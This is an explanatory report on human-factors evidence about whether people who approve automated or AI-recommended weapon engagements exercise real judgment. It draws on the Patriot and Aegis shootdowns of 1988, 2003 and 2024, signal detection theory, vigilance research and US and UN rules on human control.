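# Can People Who Approve Weapon Engagements Exercise Real Judgment? The Human Factors Evidence

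## What does an engagement approver do, and what would real judgment require?

In many modern weapon systems and targeting programs, a computer picks out a possible target, and a person called the engagement approver must consent, or has a chance to veto, before a weapon fires at it. The role is decades old. The US Army fielded the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, in January 1984 (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). More recently, attention has turned to officers who approve targets that software proposes. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) traces this interest to reports that Israel in Gaza and armies in the Russia–Ukraine war use such software.

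An approver may weigh each proposed engagement or simply press the button. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines which of these happens and under what conditions.

### One air-defense engagement

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and divides an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, adds crew roles and timings. This is a class presentation from MIT, and its crew roles come from a newspaper interview, so the timings are good for orders of magnitude only. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

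1. *Detection.* The radar picks up an object. Radar aircraft and other sensors may report it too. Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds.
2. *Track.* The computer opens a track, its record of one detected object, with position, movement and assigned identity. From here on the crew works from the record.
3. *Classification.* The software sorts the track by type, for instance airplane, cruise missile or ballistic missile.
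4. *Identification.* Now someone has to settle whose it is. The crew can send a coded radio query, which equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically. If no answer comes, the tactical control officer, who is in charge of identification and of the decision to engage, can look up the track's flight history or turn to other sources. The console shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. With an assistant's help, all this takes 10 to 60 seconds.
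5. *Recommendation.* The system puts the track forward as a target, and the crew has to apply the rules of engagement, the orders that lay down when it may fire.
6. *Consent or veto.* The officer approves the launch or stops it, depending on the operating mode.
7. *Launch.* Choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds or so.
8. *Possible abort.* The operator can still abort the missile in flight.

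That adds up to 50 to 100 seconds. According to Bertuccelli, the whole flight of an Al Samoud, a short-range Iraqi missile, lasts three to four minutes.

The approver's role at step six depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if a person consents, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan call these management by consent and management by exception in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, and report that the operator in automatic mode has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. An approver who is distracted, confused or still thinking when the time runs out therefore blocks the launch in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode.

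Overseeing the automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and intervenes when needed. Cummings and colleagues stress that the supervisor interacts intermittently with a computer, and the computer interacts with the process. A Patriot officer therefore knows what is in the sky mostly from the console. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Operators have few chances to influence the steps leading to an engagement, so they can only let the system run or stop it.

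The Army gave Patriot an automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast, and intercepting them takes too many calculations, for a person to take part in each step. But that reasoning came from Safeguard, an earlier system meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns, where Hawley considers misidentification much more likely (in 2003 Patriot units shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet). The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode at all. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley's account is the testimony of one insider, who describes it as personal, but it agrees with the other two sources on how the modes work.

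### One approval of a target that software proposes

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions of such software, which can filter and flag information to describe a situation, predict events such as enemy troop movements, and make recommendations. They also condense published military doctrine into four phases of targeting. First, commanders set objectives. Staff then identify and list targets and choose the means of attack. Next, forces carry out the mission, and finally analysts assess the result.

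In a hypothetical case, a headquarters wants to cut an opposing force's ammunition supply. Its software goes through drone video, intercepted calls and old reports, and flags a warehouse that trucks visit at night. It forecasts the next delivery, ranks the warehouse high on a target list and suggests a weapon. The approver, an officer, opens the entry and reads the summary and as much of the underlying evidence as the interface shows. The officer considers whether the building is a lawful target and who else may be inside, then approves the entry, rejects it or sends it back for more work. If the entry is approved, an aircrew attacks the warehouse some time later.

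In one respect this officer is better placed than the Patriot crew, because no missile is on its way and nothing happens if the officer does nothing. Blanchard and Bruun note that when an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the error can lead straight to an attack, whereas an error by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. The approver's job is therefore to stop a false identification from leading to a strike. They warn that this safeguard can fail unnoticed if the person becomes a "passive approver" of whatever the system recommends.

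The officer also has difficulties that the Patriot crew does not. The software has already chosen which of many thousands of records to show, so the officer may never see a fact that would clear the warehouse. The attack may come long after the officer consents, and families may have moved in by then. It can also be hard to say who decided. Blanchard and Bruun note that force is used in the third phase, but that the decision to use it can originate in any of the first three, and that in practice the phases overlap and run in both directions. An analyst, a lawyer, a commander and a pilot may each believe that someone else did the real check.

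### Four questions about judgment

People ordinarily hold someone responsible for an act on two conditions: that the person knew what they were doing, and that they had control over whether it happened. A nurse who injects a mislabeled drug lacks the knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail lacks the control. There are hard cases (some ignorance is itself a person's fault), but the two conditions are enough to turn a vague demand for "real judgment" into questions that an experiment or an accident investigation can answer:

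- Does the approver perceive the relevant facts?
- Does the approver understand why the system proposes this target?
- Does the approver have time to check?
- Does the approver refuse when the proposal is wrong?

Perception and understanding concern the approver's knowledge, while time and refusal concern the approver's control. An approver might do well on some of these and badly on others. A radar officer may see every symbol on the console but have no idea why the computer has turned one of them red. A targeting officer may understand the software thoroughly but have a queue that leaves half a minute for each entry.

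Researchers' standard concept for the knowledge half is situation awareness. Cummings and colleagues give the usual three levels, taken from the psychologist Mica Endsley: perceiving the important cues, comprehending the situation, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a Patriot officer notices that a track is descending and has not answered the radio query, but an officer who notices only this could still shoot down a friendly aircraft. At the second, the officer realizes that a friendly jet returning to a nearby base with a broken transponder would look just like this. At the third, the officer expects such a jet to slow down soon and turn toward the runway, and can watch for that before firing.

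### Measuring refusal

Counting the wrong proposals an approver refuses is not enough to measure judgment, because an approver who refuses everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates two things that this count combines. Sensitivity is how well a person tells targets from non-targets. The criterion is how much evidence the person demands before saying "target".

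Both come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real targets that the person approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the person approves. The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

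c = −0.5 [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

An approver who consents to 84% of real targets and 16% of false ones has d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −0.5 (1 − 1) = 0. The sensitivity is fairly good and the criterion leans neither way. A negative c means that the person approves readily, a positive c that the person holds back. Here is the same approver beside three others:

| Approver | Real targets approved | False targets approved | d' | c |
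|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | about 2 | 0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 50% | about 2 | about −1 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | about 2 | about +1 |
| Nominal | 93% | 93% | 0 | about −1.5 |

The neutral, lenient and strict approvers are equally good at telling valid targets from invalid ones, but they differ in how much evidence they require before approving. The nominal approver cannot tell valid targets from invalid ones at all and approves nearly every engagement.

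Reports from the field tend to give approval rates, which can be the same for a person who stops half the errors and one who contributes nothing. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong. The lenient approver consents to 88 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, 93 in all. The nominal approver also consents to about 93, of which 84 are right and 9 wrong. To tell the two apart, a journalist or an inspector would need to know which proposals were wrong. Experimenters know because they planted the errors, but in war people often find out late or never.

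A lenient criterion can also be a reasonable choice. Bertuccelli compares the two ways in which a Patriot crew can go wrong: failing to fire at an incoming missile could cost thousands of lives, while firing at a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. In the standard model, the criterion that minimizes expected losses is

c = (1/d') × ln [(probability of a non-target × cost of a false alarm) / (probability of a target × cost of a miss)]

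Suppose an approver with d' = 2 thinks a track is as likely to be hostile as friendly and counts a miss as 100 times worse than a false alarm. The formula gives c of about −2.3, so the approver would fire at practically every hostile track and about 90% of friendly ones. This approver can discriminate normally and is following the stakes as given, even though the result looks like rubber-stamping from outside. Better information or a different weighting of the two errors would be the remedy, and telling the crew to pay more attention would do little.

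The model has limits. It assumes that the evidence for targets and for non-targets forms two bell curves of equal width, and it gives no finite value when someone approves 100% or 0% of a category, so researchers have to adjust those rates slightly. Bertuccelli doubts that it fully describes Patriot crews, because it leaves out time and pressure. The model also scores only the answer, so an approver who refuses a wrong proposal on a lucky hunch scores the same as one who understood the problem. Perception, understanding and time therefore need separate tests.

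### What official rules ask of approvers

The main US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though software may find, cue and prioritize them first. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can step in. Patriot's two modes correspond fairly closely to these categories. Autonomous weapons must pass a senior review, except for supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles in a sudden or massed attack.

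The directive's requirements affecting the approver cover equipment and training. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in the system's capabilities. These provisions help with perception and part of understanding. None sets a minimum time for checking proposals or a required rate for catching wrong ones. The directive lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure but does not mention automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the available evidence.

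This text may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline for the update was in early September.

A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has spent years on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft as of December 18, 2025, includes context-appropriate human judgement and control and the training of operators. More than 70 states supported making a standard of this kind binding at the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The draft discussed there had a provision on preventing automation bias. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed it and urged states to discuss at which points the risk arises and which measures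 would help.

States kept revising the text. One argument was over the phrase "control and human judgment", which Greece accepted although it preferred the earlier wording, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. It also asked states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias, but "bias" there could mean prejudice in the data as easily as over-reliance by the operator. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. After so many late changes, the March paragraph is a poor guide to what the report contains on automation bias.

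The officer with the warehouse on the screen falls largely outside both sets of rules. The UN draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The US directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it leaves out a program that only produces a list of targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI-generated target lists.

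## Why did trained crews shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft?

The Pentagon's directive relies on readable displays and trained operators. American crews had both, to some extent, when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, a British jet and a US Navy jet in 2003, and another Navy jet in 2024. Military investigators examined each event in detail. The services have kept parts of the record secret, but enough is public to distinguish what the equipment showed, what the crew believed and what someone could have checked before firing. These differ a good deal from one event to the next.

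### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and an American unit shot the aircraft down. In a second incident, the software mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of how the Army had handled the human side of the system.

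Patriot units work under Air Force control, but a unit could defend itself against a missile aimed at its own radar. Hawley counts the Tornado shot as permissible self-defense on that ground. The software misclassified the Tornado as such a missile, which misled the crew and probably also removed their need to ask anyone outside the unit before firing.

The F/A-18 was shot down after units changed their procedures in response to the Tornado loss. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so units began keeping their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. In effect, bringing the launchers to ready had become the way to consent to firing, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. Then radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer overseeing engagements from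 battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," which allowed the system to fire automatically.

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot, and either did not know or did not remember that the subordinate batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The newest type of Patriot missile switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. With no ballistic missile there, the seeker detected the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

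No one in this sequence clearly decided to kill. The director did not mean to fire, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what it had hit. Paying attention to the screen would not have been enough, because the screen showed a ballistic missile. The jet might have survived if the director had confirmed the operating mode with the batteries before giving the order. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which has the same effect as standby but requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011).

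US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and two, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. That percentage is well known, but it rests on so few cases that the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, so the rate could be far from typical. Still, the errors were not a negligible fraction of the engagements.

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" among operators, and asked Hawley's laboratory how things had reached this point. Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. The team traced most of the trouble to decisions others had made years before.

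The team named two causes. The first was "undisciplined automation", in which designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators whatever the system could not handle. Nobody had worked out what those remaining tasks were, or whether a person could do them. The second was "automation misuse", in this case automation bias among the crews. Hawley attributes that bias to an organizational culture in Patriot that stressed "trusting the system without question", training that consisted largely of rote drills, and an Army that tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

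The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from before the war, when a series of operational tests showed that Patriot's software misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and training and procedures did not cover it. Crews therefore had little reason to suspect that the system was mistaking aircraft for missiles. Measured against the four questions about judgment, these crews mainly lacked understanding.

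Hawley had a stake in the answer because he had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. A warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley's team also looked for a broad explanation, because Vane did not want another analysis of the operators' actions, which the boards of inquiry had already examined in classified reports. Hawley's account therefore covers the institution around the crews better than the seconds before each launch.

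An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the F/A-18 engagement. It held that there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning what happened.

Evidence that the track was false may well have existed somewhere in the system. That alone does not support the board's conclusion, because a person who believed a ballistic missile was arriving may not have been able to find the evidence, understand it and act on it before impact. But Hawley's charge is also hard to verify, because the board's reports are classified. His view that the shootdowns were "waiting to happen" could be influenced by hindsight, though the warning and the failed tests came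 before the shootdowns, which partly answers that concern.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defense system at sea, links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the fight, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

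*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compares the crew's testimony with the ship's tapes, which recorded the position, altitude and transponder replies of every contact second by second. The testimony and the tapes differ on the two points that mattered most, whether the aircraft was climbing and what kind of aircraft it was.

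| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the recordings | What crew members remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 feet, climbing | One operator: 12,000 feet, then a descent |
| 15 | about 11,000 feet, climbing | One operator: 11,000 feet; another: 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet, climbing | One operator heard that it had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet, climbing | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet; 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
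| 8 (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The recollections come from interviews held days later, but the crew already held the false belief on the day of the shootdown. That day they reported shooting at an F-14 fighter at 7,800 feet, flying at 445 knots and descending. The recordings show the airliner flying at about 385 knots.

The reviewing officers thought a real signal had led to the belief that the airliner was an F-14. Military aircraft can answer a transponder query in Mode II, while both civilian and military aircraft can use Mode III. The airliner sent only a Mode III code, but about three minutes after it took off, the ship's identification supervisor reported a Mode II code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s.

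The supervisor's device queried aircraft within a chosen band of distance, which the operator had to move by hand. The band was still set on the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Signals carried unusually far in that day's weather, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The reply appeared only once, but by then the report had gone out over the ship's internal circuits, and an operator had tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display.

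The altitude reports are less well explained. The tactical information coordinator, a console operator, announced at every break on the circuit that the aircraft was descending, and by some accounts was yelling toward the end. The operator's own screen would have shown a steady climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure an attack has begun may reject data that do not fit and perceive what they expect an attack to look like.

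*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history command, offers a more mechanical cause. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet descending toward a carrier far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet, not the airliner. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. It shows an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, when that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots. But the number dropped out of the system forty seconds later, before the launch, so the mix-up explains the reported speed better than the last altitude reports.

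The captain's adviser on air warfare could have checked the reports of a descent that he relayed, because a console directly in front of him displayed the correct altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified about the operators. The captain, William Rogers, was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show altitude in real time, and he usually left the small consoles to others. An officer stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged it by raising a hand. Crew members also consulted the airline timetable, but the flight was 27 minutes late, and Cox adds that the room was dark and Dubai was in a different time zone.

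Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. For much of that time he was dealing with the boats and a jammed gun, and a hard turn had thrown books and loose equipment across the room. He made his decision only 20 to 30 seconds after he first heard a report that the aircraft was descending, which left him time to glance at a screen but do little else.

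#### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Later accounts of the Iran Air 655 shootdown often say that the system identified the aircraft correctly and the crew overrode it. EBSCO's article says the transponder system reported a commercial airliner. *The Iran Air 655 Tragedy*, on MiGFlug's commercial website, gives a more careful version, in which Aegis correctly identified a climbing aircraft with a civilian code and the crew misinterpreted the data.

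The official record partly supports this. Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. But Aegis did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size. The Mode III code did not prove the aircraft was civilian either, because Iranian military aircraft had also used that mode and sometimes followed commercial air routes.

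Aegis held data pointing toward an airliner, which the crew misread or never consulted, but it made no recommendation to hold fire that they could have overridden. An operator first labeled the track "unknown-assumed enemy" under standing instructions, and the crew then labeled it "F-14". Once those labels were in the system, anyone looking at the large display saw a human mistake presented as authoritative system output.

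A nearby frigate, USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft on a less capable radar, and its captain, David Carlson, dismissed it as a threat. This is often cited as proof that a crew could judge the aircraft correctly. According to Cox, Carlson thought it was an airliner but did not say so because he assumed Vincennes had better information. In Fogarty's timeline, Carlson only rated the aircraft a non-threat, based on its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of fighter radar signals and past experience. Two of his crew had recognized a routine flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Carlson learned only after the crash that his specialists had identified the commercial transponder.

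#### How the reviewers judged it

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about which error had mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to verify it. Crowe doubted that any single report would have changed the outcome. He thought the ship would have fired on an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft that closed in without answering warnings, whether or not anyone had called it an F-14. In signal detection terms, Crowe was describing a very lenient criterion for firing, which the Navy had encouraged after an Iraqi aircraft hit another US ship, USS Stark, the year before. Crowe recommended dropping the censure, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew it.

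Fogarty found no negligence. Cox reports that Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters in pursuit of the boats, which the public version of the inquiry left out. Cox adds that some naval officers, including captains of other ships at the scene, thought Rogers had put himself in the position where he had so little time. Investigators who start with the final minutes will tend to treat the shortage of time as a given.

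### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of December 21, 2024, Greenwich time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a redacted report of its investigation in December 2025.

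According to an Air Force Times timeline drawn from the investigation, the strike group launched attacks on Yemen at around 5 p.m. From about 6 until just after 9, the cruiser Gettysburg was without Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The Houthis responded sooner than expected, and the Navy switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors about it. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody tagged the two jets still in the air "unknown" instead of "friendly".

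Gettysburg fired at 11:25 and 11:26. A lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed tracks in blue, the color for friendly forces, where a missile was supposed to be. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch for the strike group, did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

The equipment had been failing for weeks. Besides problems with Link 16, The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists intermittent faults in the system that queries transponders. The system left old signals on the screen and failed to match others to tracks. Shortly before the shots, the crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too. The people on watch did not know the identification system was down. A senior officer told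 reporters that the fault was a software problem found across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

An unanswered query means little if the equipment that sends it is broken. Unless the crew knows about the fault and looks for other evidence, it will take the silence as a sign of an enemy. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the two systems were working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they blamed people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

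The investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They found that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, that he had low situation awareness, and that his team could not help him regain it. They also found that he had the ability to understand and reduce the equipment and training problems beforehand. The Navy had relieved him of command in January 2025.

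The other central finding was that crews across the strike group failed to give him "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly, whatever one's rank, when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (Task & Purpose, 2025) quotes investigators as concluding that these crews had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". Investigators also thought that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot.

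The finding of sufficient information can be reconciled with the list of broken equipment because the information was spread across the group. People aboard the carrier must have known the jets were in the air, since they were preparing to land them, but the cruiser's crew thought all the jets had landed. Each fact needed to reach someone who could stop the launch. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the service's own summary, emphasizes a lack of joint training and cohesion. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Joint exercises before the deployment had also been short, and one official complained that the group never got the chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

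### Different errors, opposite remedies

| Aircraft | What the system supplied | What the crew believed | What somebody could have checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A wrong classification | An anti-radiation missile was attacking | Whether the classification was reliable, had the Army told crews of the failed tests |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A false track, with automatic firing enabled | A ballistic missile was coming, and "ready" meant only ready | The batteries' operating mode |
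| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Correct altitude and civilian-type code, plus one stray military signal | An F-14 was descending to attack | The altitude on the nearest console |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Faulty identification and an "unknown" tag | A cruise missile was coming, and friendly jets had landed | The state of the equipment, and the carrier's list of jets still in the air |

Excessive trust in computers explains the Patriot incidents fairly well, but it does not explain all of these cases. The Patriot crews should have trusted the machine less, but that would have been bad advice for the captain of Vincennes, who relied on what people told him while the correct altitude was in the computer. The Gettysburg crew needed to know that one particular source of evidence had failed, so that they would stop counting a missing reply against an aircraft.

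The crews all expected to be attacked. The Patriot units had learned to react quickly. Intelligence had warned Vincennes of trouble over the July 4 weekend, and Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times before Gettysburg fired. In that setting, crews start by assuming that an ambiguous contact is probably hostile, so it is partly reasonable for them to require less evidence before firing. The expectation becomes dangerous when it also affects what operators report. On Vincennes, operators who expected a diving fighter reported a dive, and the captain then took that report as another reason to fire.

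Shared information had a similar effect. Several people on Vincennes said that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If four people repeat what they heard on one circuit, their reports are little more evidence than a single report. An engagement approver who hears everyone agree can't easily tell whether the reports are independent.

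The investigators also judged the approvers by different standards. Crowe asked whether Rogers had acted sensibly "given what was in his mind at the time" and cleared him. The Navy's investigators in 2024 judged the captain of Gettysburg against all the information available and faulted him. The altitude on the nearby console would have counted heavily against the crew of Vincennes under the later standard, and the Gettysburg captain's belief that his own jets had landed would have counted in his favor under Crowe's. Part of the difference between the verdicts is therefore due to the standards used, not to how well either man exercised judgment.

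### What accident cases cannot show

The military convenes a board after a shootdown, but usually not after an operator decides that something about a track is wrong and holds fire. Often no one records that decision. Accident files therefore contain approvers' failures and almost none of their successes.

This makes the two-in-eleven figure much less informative than it looks. It is a share of engagements, not a false-alarm rate. If Patriot's software produced only two false tracks during the invasion and the crews let the system fire at both, their false-alarm rate would be 100%. If it produced 200 and the crews rejected 198, the rate would be 1%, which would be impressive. Either way, there would have been 11 engagements and two lost aircraft.

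The records contain some evidence of restraint. Rogers told his superiors that he intended to engage at 20 miles, and his adviser asked to do so, but Rogers held off because the ship had picked up no fighter radar signals. Gettysburg tracked a third friendly jet without firing, although that may have been due to luck or a change in the situation as easily as good judgment. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews came close to shooting down friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War. In the month before the Iran Air disaster, US ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners, but there is no count of how often a captain came close to firing and decided against it.

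Memory and institutional interest distort the record further. Witnesses from Vincennes testified after learning that they had killed 290 people and talking with one another. The Pentagon first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, and it overstated the plane's speed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported once the inquiry was public. The data tapes corrected those points. Tapes can show what a console displayed or which button someone pressed, but not whether anyone was looking at the screen.

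An investigator also cannot rerun the event with one thing changed. Crist and Crowe read the same report and disagreed on whether a correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Nobody can say whether a crew with less automation would have spared the Tornado, or whether one firm objection on Gettysburg would have stopped the launch, and experiments are needed to settle questions of that kind.

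## Can people stay alert for a rare decision?

Research on watchkeeping began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why radar observers on British patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. The observers were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council review from the early 1990s.

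Mackworth built a simple imitation of the job, in which people watched a clock hand move around a blank dial in regular steps for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments reproduced it. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reprints curves from three laboratories in which detection starts between about 67% and 85% and falls within two hours to between just over 50% and 75%.

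Mackworth also found that a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so complaining about operators' "lack of vigilance", as the Army's air-defense commander did after the Patriot shootdowns, is unlikely to help much.

### Fewer detections without poorer discrimination

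Suppose an operator starts a watch by reporting 84% of real signals and 16% of non-signals, and an hour later reports 69% and 7%. Sensitivity (d') has barely changed, from 1.99 to 1.97, but the criterion has risen from 0 to about +0.5. The operator can still tell signals from non-signals about as well as before, but now requires more evidence before reporting one.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about how often the decrement is of this kind. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers adopted a stricter criterion but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. To reconcile these results, Raja Parasuraman argued in 1979 that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found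 losses of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task.

Some of those losses may be artifacts. Many watchkeepers raise almost no false alarms, so when they become stricter about what counts as a target, their false-alarm rate can barely fall. Only their hit rate drops, and the formula then shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 by asking people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Some participants also saw lures, words for other animals that were similar enough to produce false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures, only the criterion had changed. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning but don't think it justifies dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity.

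People can also stop looking. If the operator above ignores the screen for a fifth of the time, hits fall from 84% to 67% and false alarms from 16% to 13%. The formulas then give a d' of about 1.6 and a stricter criterion, even though the operator's eyesight and standards have not changed. McCarley and Yamani (2021) fitted curves that separate such lapses from changes in sensitivity and criterion, and found evidence of all three. Klein and Feltmate report that another group applied the method to a larger data set and found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

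Of the three changes, the stricter criterion has the strongest support, followed by lapses in attention. The distinction matters because an alarm can regain the attention of someone who has looked away, but it will not make a reluctant person more willing to report a doubtful signal.

### Rare signals

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even before they get tired. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. A larger disk appeared in 2% to 36% of rows, depending on the group. Groups that saw targets more often caught a larger share of them, but also raised more false alarms.

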